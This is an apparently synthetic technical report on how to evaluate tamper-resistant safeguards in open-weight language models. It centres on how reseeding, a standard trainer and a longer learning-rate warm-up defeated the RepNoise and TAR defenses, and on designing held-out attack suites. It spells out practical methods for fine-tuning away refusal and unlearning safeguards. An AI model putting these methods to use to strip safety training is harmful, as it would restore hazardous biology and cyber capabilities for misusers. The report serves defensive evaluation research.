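# Evaluating Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight Models: Methods and Metrics

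## What is tested when a safeguard is tested for tamper resistance

A large language model is a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Some developers keep the weights private and sell access through a website or a programming interface. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The Chinese Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek families are well-known examples of open-weight models.

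A developer who publishes a model's weights gives up most of the usual tools against misuse. The operator of a private model can filter prompts and answers, monitor accounts, ban users and withdraw a faulty model, as OpenAI did with an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast that withdrawal with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with more than three million downloads a month. OpenAI cannot take those copies back, and anyone who runs one can easily switch off any external filter that came with it.

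In this report, a safeguard is a property that the developer trains into a model's weights to limit misuse. Tampering means changing the weights, or the model's internal activations as it runs, to weaken a safeguard. A defense is a training method meant to make a safeguard survive tampering, and a tamper-resistance test measures how much tampering the safeguard survives.

### Refusal and absent knowledge

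Most safeguards in use are refusals. The developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with answers that decline them. This changes only how the model responds to such requests, and the knowledge needed to comply is still in the weights.

Another kind of safeguard aims to leave the model without hazardous knowledge. The developer either filters hazardous material out of the training data or trains the finished model to do badly on it, which researchers call unlearning. Unlearning uses a forget set, which contains data the model should not know, and a retain set, which contains data on which it should stay competent. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes the goal as decoupling dangerous capabilities from general intelligence.

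If a model lacks the knowledge an attacker wants, the attacker has to train it in, which takes data and computing time. Removing a refusal only requires changing how the model behaves. In principle, missing knowledge is therefore a stronger safeguard than refusal, provided that the knowledge is really missing.

### Fine-tuning

The standard way to tamper with a model is fine-tuning: training it further on a smaller set of examples. Each step of fine-tuning takes a batch of examples, computes how badly the model predicts them (the loss, L), works out for every weight which direction of change would reduce the loss, and moves the weight a little that way. In the simplest version, with θ standing for the whole list of weights,

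θ (new) = θ (old) − η · ∇L(θ),

where ∇L, the gradient, lists for every weight how steeply the loss rises as that weight increases, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the move. The minus sign makes each weight move the opposite way, toward a lower loss. With a very small learning rate, a thousand steps may change almost nothing. With a very large one the model forgets how to write. Attackers and evaluators both have to find the useful range in between, and it differs from model to model.

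Full-parameter fine-tuning updates every weight, which takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) needs less because it freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. It replaces a layer's d × k weight matrix W with W + BA, where B is d × r, A is r × k, and the rank r is small. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers instead of about 16.8 million, or less than one percent as many. This lets people with modest hardware fine-tune models. LoRA also restricts the changes an attacker can make, so a defense may hold against LoRA but fail against full-parameter fine-tuning, or the reverse, and a result for one is weak evidence about the other.

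Casper and colleagues cite work in which even harmless fine-tuning weakened safeguards. People also remove safeguards deliberately. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face in July 2026 under tags such as "uncensored" and "abliterated", which signal that someone has removed the safeguards.

### How close open-weight models are to the frontier

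Tamper resistance matters largely because open-weight models are only months behind the best private models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag by taking each open-weight model's score on a common index and looking back to the first day on which a publicly available private model had reached that score. By this measure, on December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

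Cyberattack skills are a more relevant comparison because they are among the capabilities that safeguards are meant to restrict. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports tests of two open-weight models released in the first half of 2026. They performed about as well as private models from four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. *Open-weight models*, a running collection of measurements by the research group Epoch AI, puts the gap at six to seven months for cyber skills in October 2026 and an average of four months for general ability earlier that year.

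These figures probably make the open models look somewhat better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Amazon's (2026) launch results for Ergo show the same pattern. On DeepSWE, a public programming benchmark, Ergo scored 74.2 and Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71.3, but on Amazon's own held-out programming tasks, Ergo scored 65.4 and Opus 5.5 scored 85.3.

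The gap can also be wide on the hardest tasks. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the newly released Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that the model reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 still completed the whole attack in one of ten runs, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting it.

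GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model of June 2026, refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, AISI asked again. So unless safeguards in open weights can be made to last, capabilities that private developers now keep behind filters and account checks are likely to be available without them within a year, and perhaps much sooner.

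### The formal definition

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, set the problem up as a game with two moves. A defender takes a model with weights θ, applies a safeguard G, and releases the result, θ_G. An attacker with unrestricted access to θ_G then runs an attack, which turns it into new weights:

θ_G′ = attack(θ_G).

The attacker has a limited budget. The paper's example is 500 steps of fine-tuning.

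The test uses a safety metric and a capabilities metric. The safety metric is high when the model is safe, and the attacker tries to lower it. If the safeguard is meant to keep knowledge out of the model, this metric is the model's error rate on questions about the forget set. If the safeguard is meant to make the model refuse requests, it is one minus the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a refusal. The capabilities metric measures what the model should still do well, such as answering general-knowledge questions or holding a conversation. The safeguard is tamper-resistant if the capabilities metric of θ_G is high and the safety metric of θ_G′ stays high across A_test, a broad set of strong attacks.

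This definition needs a budget because an attacker with unlimited resources can defeat any safeguard. An attacker who could train a comparable model from scratch would not need θ_G, so Tamirisa and colleagues exclude attackers who spend a significant fraction of the original training cost. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that a defense can at best make this onerous. Tamper resistance is therefore always a matter of degree, relative to a stated amount of effort.

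The capabilities metric rules out a trivial solution, which Tamirisa and colleagues point out. If a developer overwrites every weight with random noise, the model answers four-option multiple-choice questions at chance, gets 75 percent wrong, and so shows no hazardous knowledge. Five hundred steps of fine-tuning will not rebuild a language model out of noise, so the error rate stays near 75 percent after every attack in the set. This safeguard would score very well on safety alone, even though the model can no longer produce a sentence and its general knowledge score has also fallen to chance.

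Nobody would release such a model, but a defense could plausibly make a milder version of the same tradeoff. If a defense keeps dangerous virology knowledge out of a model by severely damaging its general knowledge of biology, part of the resistance comes from that damage. A retain set that contains little biology would not reveal the damage.

### Accidents, attackers and burglary ratings

The criterion "stays high across a broad range of attacks" doesn't specify how to combine the results of many attacks into one verdict. That depends on whose changes the safeguard must withstand. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2025) separates an average-case safety problem from a worst-case security problem. In the average case, an ordinary user adapts a model to a task such as company paperwork and accidentally removes its safeguards. In the worst case,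 an adversary sets out to remove them using any method that works.

For accidents, the average over typical fine-tuning runs is a sensible summary. For adversaries it can badly mislead. Take an invented case with 26 attacks, of which 25 leave a model guessing at 25 percent accuracy on hazardous questions, while one restores it to 65 percent. The average accuracy after attack is 26.5 percent, which looks like near-total success. A real attacker would use the one attack that works, and would have a model at 65 percent. The figure that matters for security is the lowest value of the safety metric over the whole set:

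min over attacks in A_test of safety(attack(θ_G)).

In their main comparison, Tamirisa and colleagues averaged results over up to 26 attacks. This is a fair way to compare defenses, but a weak basis for claims about determined attackers.

Even the minimum covers only the attacks that evaluators ran. The space of possible changes to billions of weights is far too large to search, so no experiment can show that a safeguard is durable in general. Qi and colleagues recommend narrower claims, modeled on those used to certify safes. A safe with a TL-15 rating has withstood an expert attacker with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't cover explosives or longer attacks, but buyers can still use it because it specifies the attacker's skill, tools and time.

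When a model safeguard is compared to a safe, the burglar's tools correspond to the kinds of attack and the data, and the minutes correspond to training steps, examples or computing power. The comparison makes model safeguards look stronger than they are in one respect, because a burglar works under time pressure and cracking one safe does not open the others. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can fail many times in private, starting from a clean copy each time, and then upload a successful version for everyone else to use.

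Two defenses with bounds of this kind appear often in the literature. One is Representation Noising (RepNoise), by Rosati and colleagues, which trains a model so that its internal representations of harmful questions and answers become more like random noise at every layer. This is meant to remove the harmful information itself. Its developers claimed that the model still refused over 90 percent of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, but acknowledged that high learning rates could break the defense.

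Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), developed by Tamirisa and colleagues, starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard. It repeatedly simulates fine-tuning attacks on the model and adjusts the weights so that the attacked copies still fail on the restricted material while ordinary performance holds. The number of fine-tuning steps TAR is claimed to resist differs between versions of the paper. Qi and colleagues cite up to 5,000, while another version puts it in the hundreds. Qi and colleagues broke both defenses with small changes to the original tests.

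### The choices behind a result

To measure tamper resistance under this definition, an evaluator has to choose the attacks, how much to tune them, the budget, the two measures, and a baseline.

An evaluation's result applies only to the attacks it runs, which are called the attack suite. The suite for TAR consisted only of fine-tuning attacks, and the suite for RepNoise also left out pruning, which deletes selected weights. For each attack, the evaluator decides how thoroughly to search for settings that work. Testing one combination of settings, such as learning rate, schedule and batch size, is a trial, and searching over many combinations is a sweep. If an attack fails in a single trial, the evaluator cannot tell whether the defense is strong or the learning rate was badly chosen.

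The budget caps the steps, examples, computing power and trials. A test with a small budget can miss a weakness completely. While developing TAR, Tamirisa and colleagues tried a training objective that made the simulated attacker's loss rise sharply for the first few steps but left it low afterwards. This variant would have passed a test that ended within those steps.

The outcome measure determines what counts as recovery. For hazardous knowledge, it is usually a proxy such as WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark that tests expert knowledge close to the dangerous kind. Evaluators use the utility measure before the attack to see how much the defense degraded the model, and after the attack to see whether the attacker has a working model or a broken one that happens to answer a few more questions correctly.

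Finally, a score needs a reference point. An accuracy of 50 percent on hazardous questions after an attack could mean nearly full recovery or hardly any, depending on what the model scored before the developer added the safeguard. The reference point also determines what the test measures. In August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned its own gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* compares the result with other existing models, including the company's private o3, which did better. That comparison helps estimate how much danger a release adds to what is already available. To measure how much work a defense makes for an attacker, the evaluator needs to run the same attack on an undefended control, which is the same base model without the defense.

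## How small changes to the attack overturned two durability results

Qi and colleagues chose to retest RepNoise and TAR because both development teams had clearly stated what their method should withstand and what would count as failure. The retests kept to those terms, using only fine-tuning attacks, most of them with settings that the original papers claimed to cover.

Qi and colleagues attacked the defended models that the developers had published, so a faulty reimplementation of the defense can't explain the failures. The RepNoise model is a version of Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has about seven billion parameters. The TAR model is a version of the slightly larger Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with knowledge relevant to biological weapons restricted. TAR's developers had released this model twice because the retain set for the first release accidentally included biology text. At the developers'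 request, Qi and colleagues report mainly on the second release.

To test RepNoise, the evaluators asked the model harmful questions from the BeaverTails dataset, and a classifier scored each answer from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). To test TAR, they used the 1,273 biosecurity questions in WMDP. The published TAR model scored about 25 percent, the same as guessing, while the original Llama model scored about 71 percent.

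### Five runs instead of one

Fine-tuning normally goes through its examples in random order. The order affects the outcome because each step starts with the weights from the previous step. A number called the seed fixes the order, so two runs with the same seed and settings should give the same result, but runs with different seeds may not.

RepNoise's test code had shuffling turned off and made the model always choose its most likely next word, so repeating the test gave the same answer. Qi and colleagues turned shuffling on, changed nothing else, and ran each attack five times with different seeds. The attacks used three learning rates and either 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples.

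They reproduced the published results with shuffling off. With shuffling on, the published figures still fell within the range of the five runs, but that range was wide at the two higher learning rates. At those rates, the worst run left the RepNoise model almost as harmful as the undefended control after the same attack.

TAR failed in the same way. Qi and colleagues reran three of the developers' attacks, five times each. According to the original paper, two had not worked and the third had raised accuracy to about 45 percent. Those figures were again within the range of the reruns, but the best of the five runs for each attack scored above 60 percent, not far below the original Llama model.

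TAR's code was supposed to shuffle the data, but Qi and colleagues found that a library function later in the program could put the examples back into a fixed order and override the chosen seed. They avoided this by shuffling the data before the program loaded it.

So the developers had reported real results, but from a single draw of a lottery. Some simple arithmetic shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that an attack succeeds with probability p each time someone runs it, and that the runs are independent. The chance of at least one success in n runs is

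1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each run of the attack has a probability p = 0.3 of succeeding, an evaluator who runs it once has a 70 percent chance of seeing it fail. An attacker who runs it five times has an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

Five failures in a row are also weak evidence that a safeguard holds. An attack that works 45 percent of the time will fail five times in a row about one time in twenty. To rule out a success rate of 5 percent with the same confidence, an evaluator would need 59 straight failures. Few evaluators can run that many trials for every attack in a suite, which is a good reason to state the number of runs behind each result.

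### Changing the training code

Two programs can carry out nominally the same attack in different ways. RepNoise's developers wrote their own fine-tuning program. Qi and colleagues replaced it with the Hugging Face SFT Trainer, a standard open-source tool that many people have used and improved, but kept the model, the data and the listed settings the same.

The attack now worked better and more consistently. The RepNoise model ended up about as harmful as the undefended control.

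This comparison is harder to interpret than the one with seeds, because the new program differed from the old one in several ways. The old program computed the loss over every token (a word or piece of a word), including the question and the padding, which is filler that brings short examples up to the length of longer ones. Part of each update therefore trained the model to predict filler. The new program computed the loss on the answers alone. Qi and colleagues also changed how the model produced its answers in the test, from always taking the most likely word to sampling among likely ones. The experiment can't show how much each change contributed.

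This hardly matters for judging security, because a real attacker would probably start with the standard tool and would have no reason to reproduce a flaw in research code. It matters more for interpreting the original result, since some of RepNoise's apparent strength may have come from a weak attack.

In RepNoise's test set, 75.3 percent of the questions also appeared in the data used to train the defense and to attack it. Qi and colleagues kept this overlap in their main comparison to stay close to the original setup. They then built a separate attack set of 4,986 examples and a test set of 699 questions, which did not overlap with each other or with the defense's training data. The defended and undefended models were again about equally harmful, so the overlap does not explain the defense's failure.

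The standard trainer also made attacks on TAR steadier and generally more successful. Here the evaluators kept the original practice of computing the loss on the whole text, excluding only padding, so a different loss is less likely to explain the improvement.

### Changing the learning-rate schedule

The learning rate can change during fine-tuning, and the way it changes is called the schedule. Many training runs begin with a warm-up, in which the rate rises gradually from near zero, and end with a decay, in which it falls again.

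One of the three TAR attacks that Qi and colleagues reran used a short warm-up followed by a constant learning rate. Its results varied a lot from seed to seed, and it sometimes failed. Qi and colleagues lengthened the warm-up and added a gradual decay, but kept the data, peak learning rate, batch size and number of steps the same.

With this schedule, the attack largely restored the model's WMDP accuracy every time, even in TAR's own code, and it worked better with the standard trainer. Because the warm-up and the decay changed together, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of either.

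Both schedules used about 8.8 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. An evaluator who reported only the attacker's steps or computing power would therefore have described the two attacks identically, although one was unreliable and the other worked consistently.

TAR's developers included several attacks with a warm-up in their test suite, but the warm-ups were all short. They did not try long enough warm-ups, which is an easy mistake to make when the useful range is unknown.

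### Why TAR resisted some attacks

To find out why some schedules failed against TAR, Qi and colleagues plotted the attacker's loss at each step. In the attacks that tended to fail, the loss rose sharply during the first few steps, when the gradients were extremely large. The researchers suspect these gradients caused large, unintended changes to the weights, which damaged the model so badly that the rest of the attack could not recover the knowledge.

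An example with a single weight, x, shows how a step can do damage even when it points in the right direction. Let the attacker's loss be

L(x) = (a/2) · x²,

which is lowest at x = 0. The gradient is ax, so one step of fine-tuning with learning rate η gives

x (new) = (1 − ηa) · x.

The constant a sets how steep the valley is. With a learning rate of η = 0.05 and a = 10, the multiplier is 0.5, and each step halves the distance to the bottom. With the same learning rate and a = 100, the multiplier is −4, so each step jumps over the bottom and lands four times as far away on the other side, and the loss grows sixteenfold. If the attacker cuts the learning rate to 0.005, the multiplier goes back to 0.5 and the attack proceeds normally.

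A warm-up has a similar effect, because it keeps the learning rate small while the gradients could destabilize training. When Qi and colleagues used the longer warm-up, the loss spike largely disappeared and the loss declined smoothly toward zero.

The example is much simpler than the real case, since it has one weight instead of eight billion and its valley is equally steep everywhere. The attacks on TAR also used AdamW, a training algorithm that rescales each update according to the size of recent gradients, so a gradient a hundred times larger does not produce a step a hundred times larger. There is good evidence that early instability protected TAR, because removing the instability removed most of the protection. How the early steps spoil the model is less certain.

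This explanation changes the meaning of one of the most impressive results in TAR's favor. Tamirisa and colleagues had shown an attack on TAR in which the loss stayed above 7 for all 1,000 steps and stopped falling after about 200. In the same attack on a model protected by LLMU, an earlier unlearning method, the loss fell to the level associated with recovery in fewer than 20 steps. TAR's long, flat curve could come from continuous resistance, which is the natural reading, or from an attack that badly damaged the model near the start and failed to repair it in the remaining steps.

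TAR's training may have encouraged this. Its simulated attacks lasted 64 steps and all began at their full learning rate, with no warm-up. A defense can do well against such attacks by disrupting them immediately. Tamirisa and colleagues had replaced their earlier objective, which hindered the attacker only briefly, with one that kept the loss high throughout the simulated attack. That fixed the problem for attacks that started abruptly, but none of the simulated attacks started gradually, so training did not expose the remaining weakness.

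### Masked gradients and adaptive attacks

Researchers have seen this pattern before in image classifiers. A classifier that labels a photograph correctly may mislabel it after a very slight change to the pixels. Attackers find such a change by computing how the classifier's error depends on each pixel, which is again a gradient. Some defenses masked that gradient, making it useless for finding the classifier's mistakes without removing them, so standard attacks failed and the defenses looked strong. An attacker who searched another way could still find the same mistakes.

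Qi and colleagues list a series of papers that broke image-classifier defenses, including *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, and *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), by Tramèr and colleagues. Leading conferences had accepted defenses that failed against slightly adapted attacks or because of minor implementation details. RepNoise's padding problem resembles these failures. Nicholas Carlini is an author of both papers and of the work on RepNoise and TAR. The list also includes a 2024 paper of his that, according to its title, breaks a defense called SABRE by fixing one line of code.

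Like defenses that mask gradients, TAR interfered with the attacker's search without removing what the attacker was searching for. Fine-tuning TAR on data without the restricted knowledge brought much of that knowledge back, which is further evidence of this. The comparison isn't exact, because attackers change the input to an image classifier but the weights of an open-weight model. TAR's early gradients were also too large to use safely, rather than uninformative.

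The usual remedy is to test with adaptive attacks, which Qi and colleagues define as attacks designed against a particular defense. An evaluator finds out why the standard attack fails, then changes the attack to get around that obstacle. Their longer warm-up is a modest example. They saw the loss spike, guessed that the spike was protecting the model, and chose a schedule that would avoid it. This required no inside information, since anyone with the weights can plot the same loss curve.

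The reruns with new seeds and the switch to a standard trainer were not adaptive, since they required no understanding of either defense. This makes the failures more serious, because a defense that only a specialist can break might still stop many people, but running a program five times takes no special expertise.

While developing TAR, Tamirisa and colleagues did some adaptive testing of their own, looking for attacks that broke intermediate versions and adding them to the suite. One attack, which combined training on the retain and forget sets, restored WMDP accuracy to 63.9 percent. After they included a short version of it among TAR's simulated attacks, the full attack reached only 24.7 percent, about the same as guessing. They argue from this that developers can patch particular weaknesses, including TAR's weakness against LoRA, which their paper had already reported.

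They may be right, and a future version of TAR could also train against attacks that raise the learning rate gradually at the start. But a developer can only patch a model before publishing it, and attackers choose their method after that.

### What the developers disclosed and revised

RepNoise's developers warned about high learning rates, but the failures described above occurred at rates they had tested themselves. Their paper, *Representation Noising* (2024), also acknowledges that the results of a procedure like theirs would tend to vary with its settings. For instance, training the defense for longer produced a model that was easy to attack. A later survey, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), lists this sensitivity among RepNoise's main limitations, along with the criticism by Qi and colleagues.

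Some independent evidence supports the negative result. When Tamirisa and colleagues compared TAR with other ways of protecting refusals, they put a RepNoise model through five fine-tuning attacks. Afterwards, jailbreaks succeeded against it 74.5 percent of the time on average, compared with 72.5 percent for a model with ordinary refusal training. This gives no sign that RepNoise helped, although the evidence is weaker than a comparison with an undefended control would be, because the two models were built on different base models.

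TAR's developers lowered their claim from 5,000 steps to hundreds when they revised their paper. The table compares the tests in the two versions. Accuracies are averaged over all the attacks in each suite, and lower is better for the defense.

| | Earlier version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks in the biosecurity suite | 28 | 26 |
| Steps per attack | 1,000 by default, 5,000 in some | 500 |
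| Biosecurity accuracy after attack | 31.3% | 35.2% |
| Chemical security accuracy after attack | 27.6% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity accuracy after attack | 29.5% | 28.6% |

For biosecurity, the area that Qi and colleagues examined, the average got worse even though the attacks became shorter. The averages for the other two areas hardly changed. Several things changed between the versions, including some details of how the developers trained the defense, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of any one correction. Because the averages differ between versions, anyone who cites a figure for TAR needs to say which version it comes from.

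The revised tests also run every attack three times with different seeds and average the results. This is better than a single run, but the best of the three runs matters more than their average to a determined attacker.

In the revised paper, Tamirisa and colleagues confirm that results at 1,000 steps vary from run to run. They trace the problem to a fault in how their code handled seeds, which meant that the test attacks presented data only in orders already used to train the defense. They maintain that, with this corrected, TAR still resists nearly all of their attacks at 500 steps.

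Their reply is reasonable but incomplete. It removes much of the direct contradiction, because the attacks by Qi and colleagues on TAR ran for 1,000 steps. But the revised suite still has no attack with a long warm-up, so it doesn't test whether a gentler start would succeed within 500 steps. The 500-step limit is also the evaluator's choice, and an attacker who needs 1,000 steps can run them with about twice the compute.

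Qi and colleagues credit both defenses as early efforts on a hard problem, and allow that the methods may make attacks harder in some cases and that further work may improve them. TAR did make some attacks less reliable, and an attacker who tried only those settings, once, might well have given up, but this is a small obstacle for a persistent attacker. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that refusal safeguards trained with TAR also weaken under simpler attacks that involve no further training.

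## Choosing attacks the defense was not trained against

The schedule that defeated TAR differed only slightly from the ones its developers had simulated in training, so an evaluator has to decide how far the test attacks should depart from the training attacks. Developers of ordinary models test them on data kept out of training, because a high score on the training data might reflect only memorization. The equivalent for a defense is a held-out attack, whose type, data or settings the developers did not use to build or tune the defense.

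TAR's training makes this quantity as small as possible:

λ₁ · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ).

E is the average over attacks drawn at random from A_train, the set of simulated attacks. L_TR is low when an attacked copy of the model makes near-random predictions about the restricted material. L_retain is low when the model still does well on other text, and λ₁ and λ₂ balance the two aims. The formula includes no attacks outside A_train. The model may also resist those, but only as a by-product, so the developers have to test for it.

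### Settings, data, method and family

The mildest held-out attacks differ from those the defense was trained against only in settings such as the number of steps, learning rate, schedule, batch size or optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes). The attacker still trains on the same text to reduce the same loss, so any obstacle the defense created is still there, but the weights follow a different path toward it.

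Fine-tuning on new data is a harder test because it changes the loss that the attacker minimizes. A defense might disrupt training on the research abstracts that its developers used, but not on textbooks that cover the same biology.

An attack that only changes the data still updates the weights in the way the developers simulated. A new fine-tuning method also changes how the weights are updated. For instance, a defense that disrupts full-parameter updates may have little effect on LoRA.

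The hardest test is a new family of attacks that involve no training, such as pruning weights or altering activations while the model runs. Many defenses work by keeping the attacker's training loss high, which doesn't protect against these attacks.

The tests are ordered by how strong the evidence for a defense is if it passes, and later tests don't always do more damage. For example, the long warm-up defeated TAR with only a change of settings.

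Developers can also choose test attacks by looking for ones that break a defense's assumptions. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga et al., 2026) surveyed fifteen defenses and found that each relies on limited assumptions about the attacker. Some keep the model safe as long as its weights or activations move by no more than a set amount. RepNoise disrupts the harmful representations that exist when the developer applies it. TAR and several others simulate a short attack. A few tie harmful training to a loss of general ability, so that a successful attacker should end up with a useless model.

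Zloczower and colleagues dropped the simplest assumption, that the attacker stops early. They applied six of the defenses to four open-weight models and ran the same LoRA attack on each defended model for 3,375 steps, at three learning rates. In all 72 runs, the defended model ended up more harmful than at release, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended control.

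The 72 results varied. The smallest increase was only 0.022, and a defense called VAA kept one model's harmfulness below 0.07 throughout, although that model had much weaker general ability than its undefended control from the start. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, at about the same point in training as in the control. Many of these defenses therefore seem to have failed before the extra training made a difference.

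*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tuned two defenses against a deliberately weakened fine-tuning attack. This often improved resistance to the weakened attack, but both defenses still failed against the full-strength version.

### What was new in TAR's test attacks

For biosecurity, Tamirisa and colleagues trained TAR against six simulated attacks of 64 steps each. All six updated every weight and used the same optimizer and batch size, with no warm-up. They differed only in their data and in which of two learning rates they used.

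The test suite contained 26 attacks of 500 steps each. The table groups them by how they differ from the training attacks, other than in number of steps.

| Difference from the simulated attacks | Number of test attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Optimizer, learning rate, schedule or batch size | 16 |
| Order of the stages in an attack that uses both the retain and forget sets | 2 |
| Retain set alone | 2 |
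| Hazardous biology text that TAR's training did not use | 2 |
| LoRA instead of full-parameter fine-tuning | 2 |
| Tampering other than fine-tuning | 0 |

Most of the suite therefore tests the mildest kind of change. Eighteen of the 26 attacks ran full-parameter fine-tuning on a single forget dataset, and only two used new hazardous text. The suites for chemical security and cybersecurity had no attacks with new hazardous text, because the developers could not obtain a good enough dataset.

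Across the 26 attacks, the TAR model answered an average of 35.2 percent of biosecurity questions correctly, compared with 70.5 percent for the undefended model. The paper lists the same 70.5 percent before and after attack, so this is probably the original model's score without any attack. Models trained with four other unlearning methods were attacked, and they scored between 61.3 and 66.0 percent afterward. They are the fairer comparison, and TAR resisted the attacks much better than they did, though it reduced the model's general capability. TAR also ended near the guessing level of 25 percent in chemical security and cybersecurity, but the undefended model scored only 47.8 and 46.4 percent in those areas, so attackers had less to recover.

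TAR's resistance extended beyond 64 steps. Tamirisa and colleagues trained versions of TAR against simulated attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, then attacked each version for 1,000 steps. The longer the simulated attacks, the longer the defense kept the attacker's loss high. This is encouraging for developers with more computing power, but how long the protection lasts depends partly on the length of the training attacks.

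Tamirisa and colleagues found that TAR was less reliable against LoRA and against some learning rates outside the training range. They attribute both weaknesses to TAR's sensitivity to the attacks used in training. This explanation fits the table, since none of the simulated attacks used LoRA and they covered only two learning rates.

### Attacks that broke earlier versions

TAR's developers added some of the attacks to the test suite because they broke intermediate versions of TAR. The clearest example is a pair of attacks that combine the retain and forget sets. The developers patched this weakness by adding a 64-step version to TAR's training. In the revised paper, this reduced average biosecurity accuracy after the two attacks from 58.7 to 29.7 percent.

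The average over all 26 attacks also fell, from 44.9 to 35.2 percent. The two patched attacks account for only about 2.2 of those 9.7 points, so the average for the other 24 must have fallen from about 43.8 to 35.7 percent. The patch seems to have helped against attacks it did not target, which is better evidence for TAR than the improvement on the two patched attacks.

Those two attacks no longer count as held out, because TAR trained on shorter versions of them. An attack that the developers never trained on but used to compare versions of the defense is harder to classify. If they try ten versions and keep the one with the best score, that score is probably somewhat too high, because that version did better than the others partly by luck.

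Machine-learning researchers deal with this by dividing their data into three parts. They train on one part, use a validation set to choose between versions, and save a test set for the end. Much of TAR's attack suite probably served as a validation set, since the developers had many of its attacks from early on.

Evaluators should still run attacks that broke earlier versions of a defense. Omitting them would make the suite easier, and evaluators should check that the developers have fixed known weaknesses. But resisting these attacks is weak evidence that the defense will resist attacks nobody has thought of yet. To get better evidence, someone outside the development team should choose the attacks after the developers have finalized the weights.

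### How well one attack predicts another

No evaluator can run every possible attack, so it helps to know which ones give similar information. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight unlearning methods, including RepNoise and TAR, to suppress hazardous biology knowledge in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and saved eight versions of the model during training for each method. Adding the public TAR model brought the total to 65 models.

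The researchers ran 11 attacks on every model. Five were prompt attacks, which add text to the question to bring the knowledge back. The other six were tampering attacks. Two altered activations, one pruned weights, and three fine-tuned the model, one of them on harmless text.

Che and colleagues tested the best model from each unlearning method with both prompt attacks and tampering attacks. The strongest prompt attack brought accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions to between 27 and 39 percent, compared with 70 percent for the original Llama model. The strongest tampering attack brought seven of the eight models to between 57 and 71 percent. The eighth, a TAR model, reached only 36 percent, but it could barely write fluent text. An evaluator who ran only the five prompt attacks would have thought that every method worked fairly well.

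To see how much the attacks overlapped, the researchers applied principal component analysis to a table of results with 65 rows and 11 columns. This technique finds a few underlying scores that can reproduce most of a table. One score would be enough if all the attacks exposed the same weakness, and close to 11 would be needed if each exposed a separate weakness. Three scores accounted for 89 percent of the variation.

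This suggests that a small suite can measure most of what a large one would, but the figure probably overstates how much the attacks overlap. Sixty-four of the models came from only eight unlearning methods applied to one base model, so many of them probably had similar scores whatever the attacks measured. The researchers repeated the analysis on nine models with refusal safeguards and found that three scores explained 96 percent of the variation, but such a small sample is weak evidence.

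The correlations between attacks are more useful for choosing a suite. Success rates for the prompt attacks correlated at 0.78 to 0.97, so the result of one largely predicts the results of the others. Tampering attacks correlated more weakly, both with prompt attacks and with each other. LoRA and full-parameter fine-tuning correlated less with each other than prompt attacks did with attacks on activations. An evaluator with a limited budget can therefore drop most of the prompt attacks but should keep both kinds of fine-tuning.

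Che and colleagues also tried to predict how well the strongest prompt attack would work from the results of only three other attacks on each model. They tested every set of three attacks, each time predicting results for an unlearning method left out of the calculation. The five most accurate sets all mixed prompt and tampering attacks. Predictions based on four attacks improved from 0.77 to 0.83, where 1 is perfect, when the four included tampering.

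The study included one strictly held-out attack, a private prompt attack that coauthors at AISI ran and the rest of the team could not see. On 60 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the AISI attack. On 64, it recovered at least as much as the five known prompt attacks. Fine-tuning therefore gives a cautious estimate of what an unknown prompt attack might achieve.

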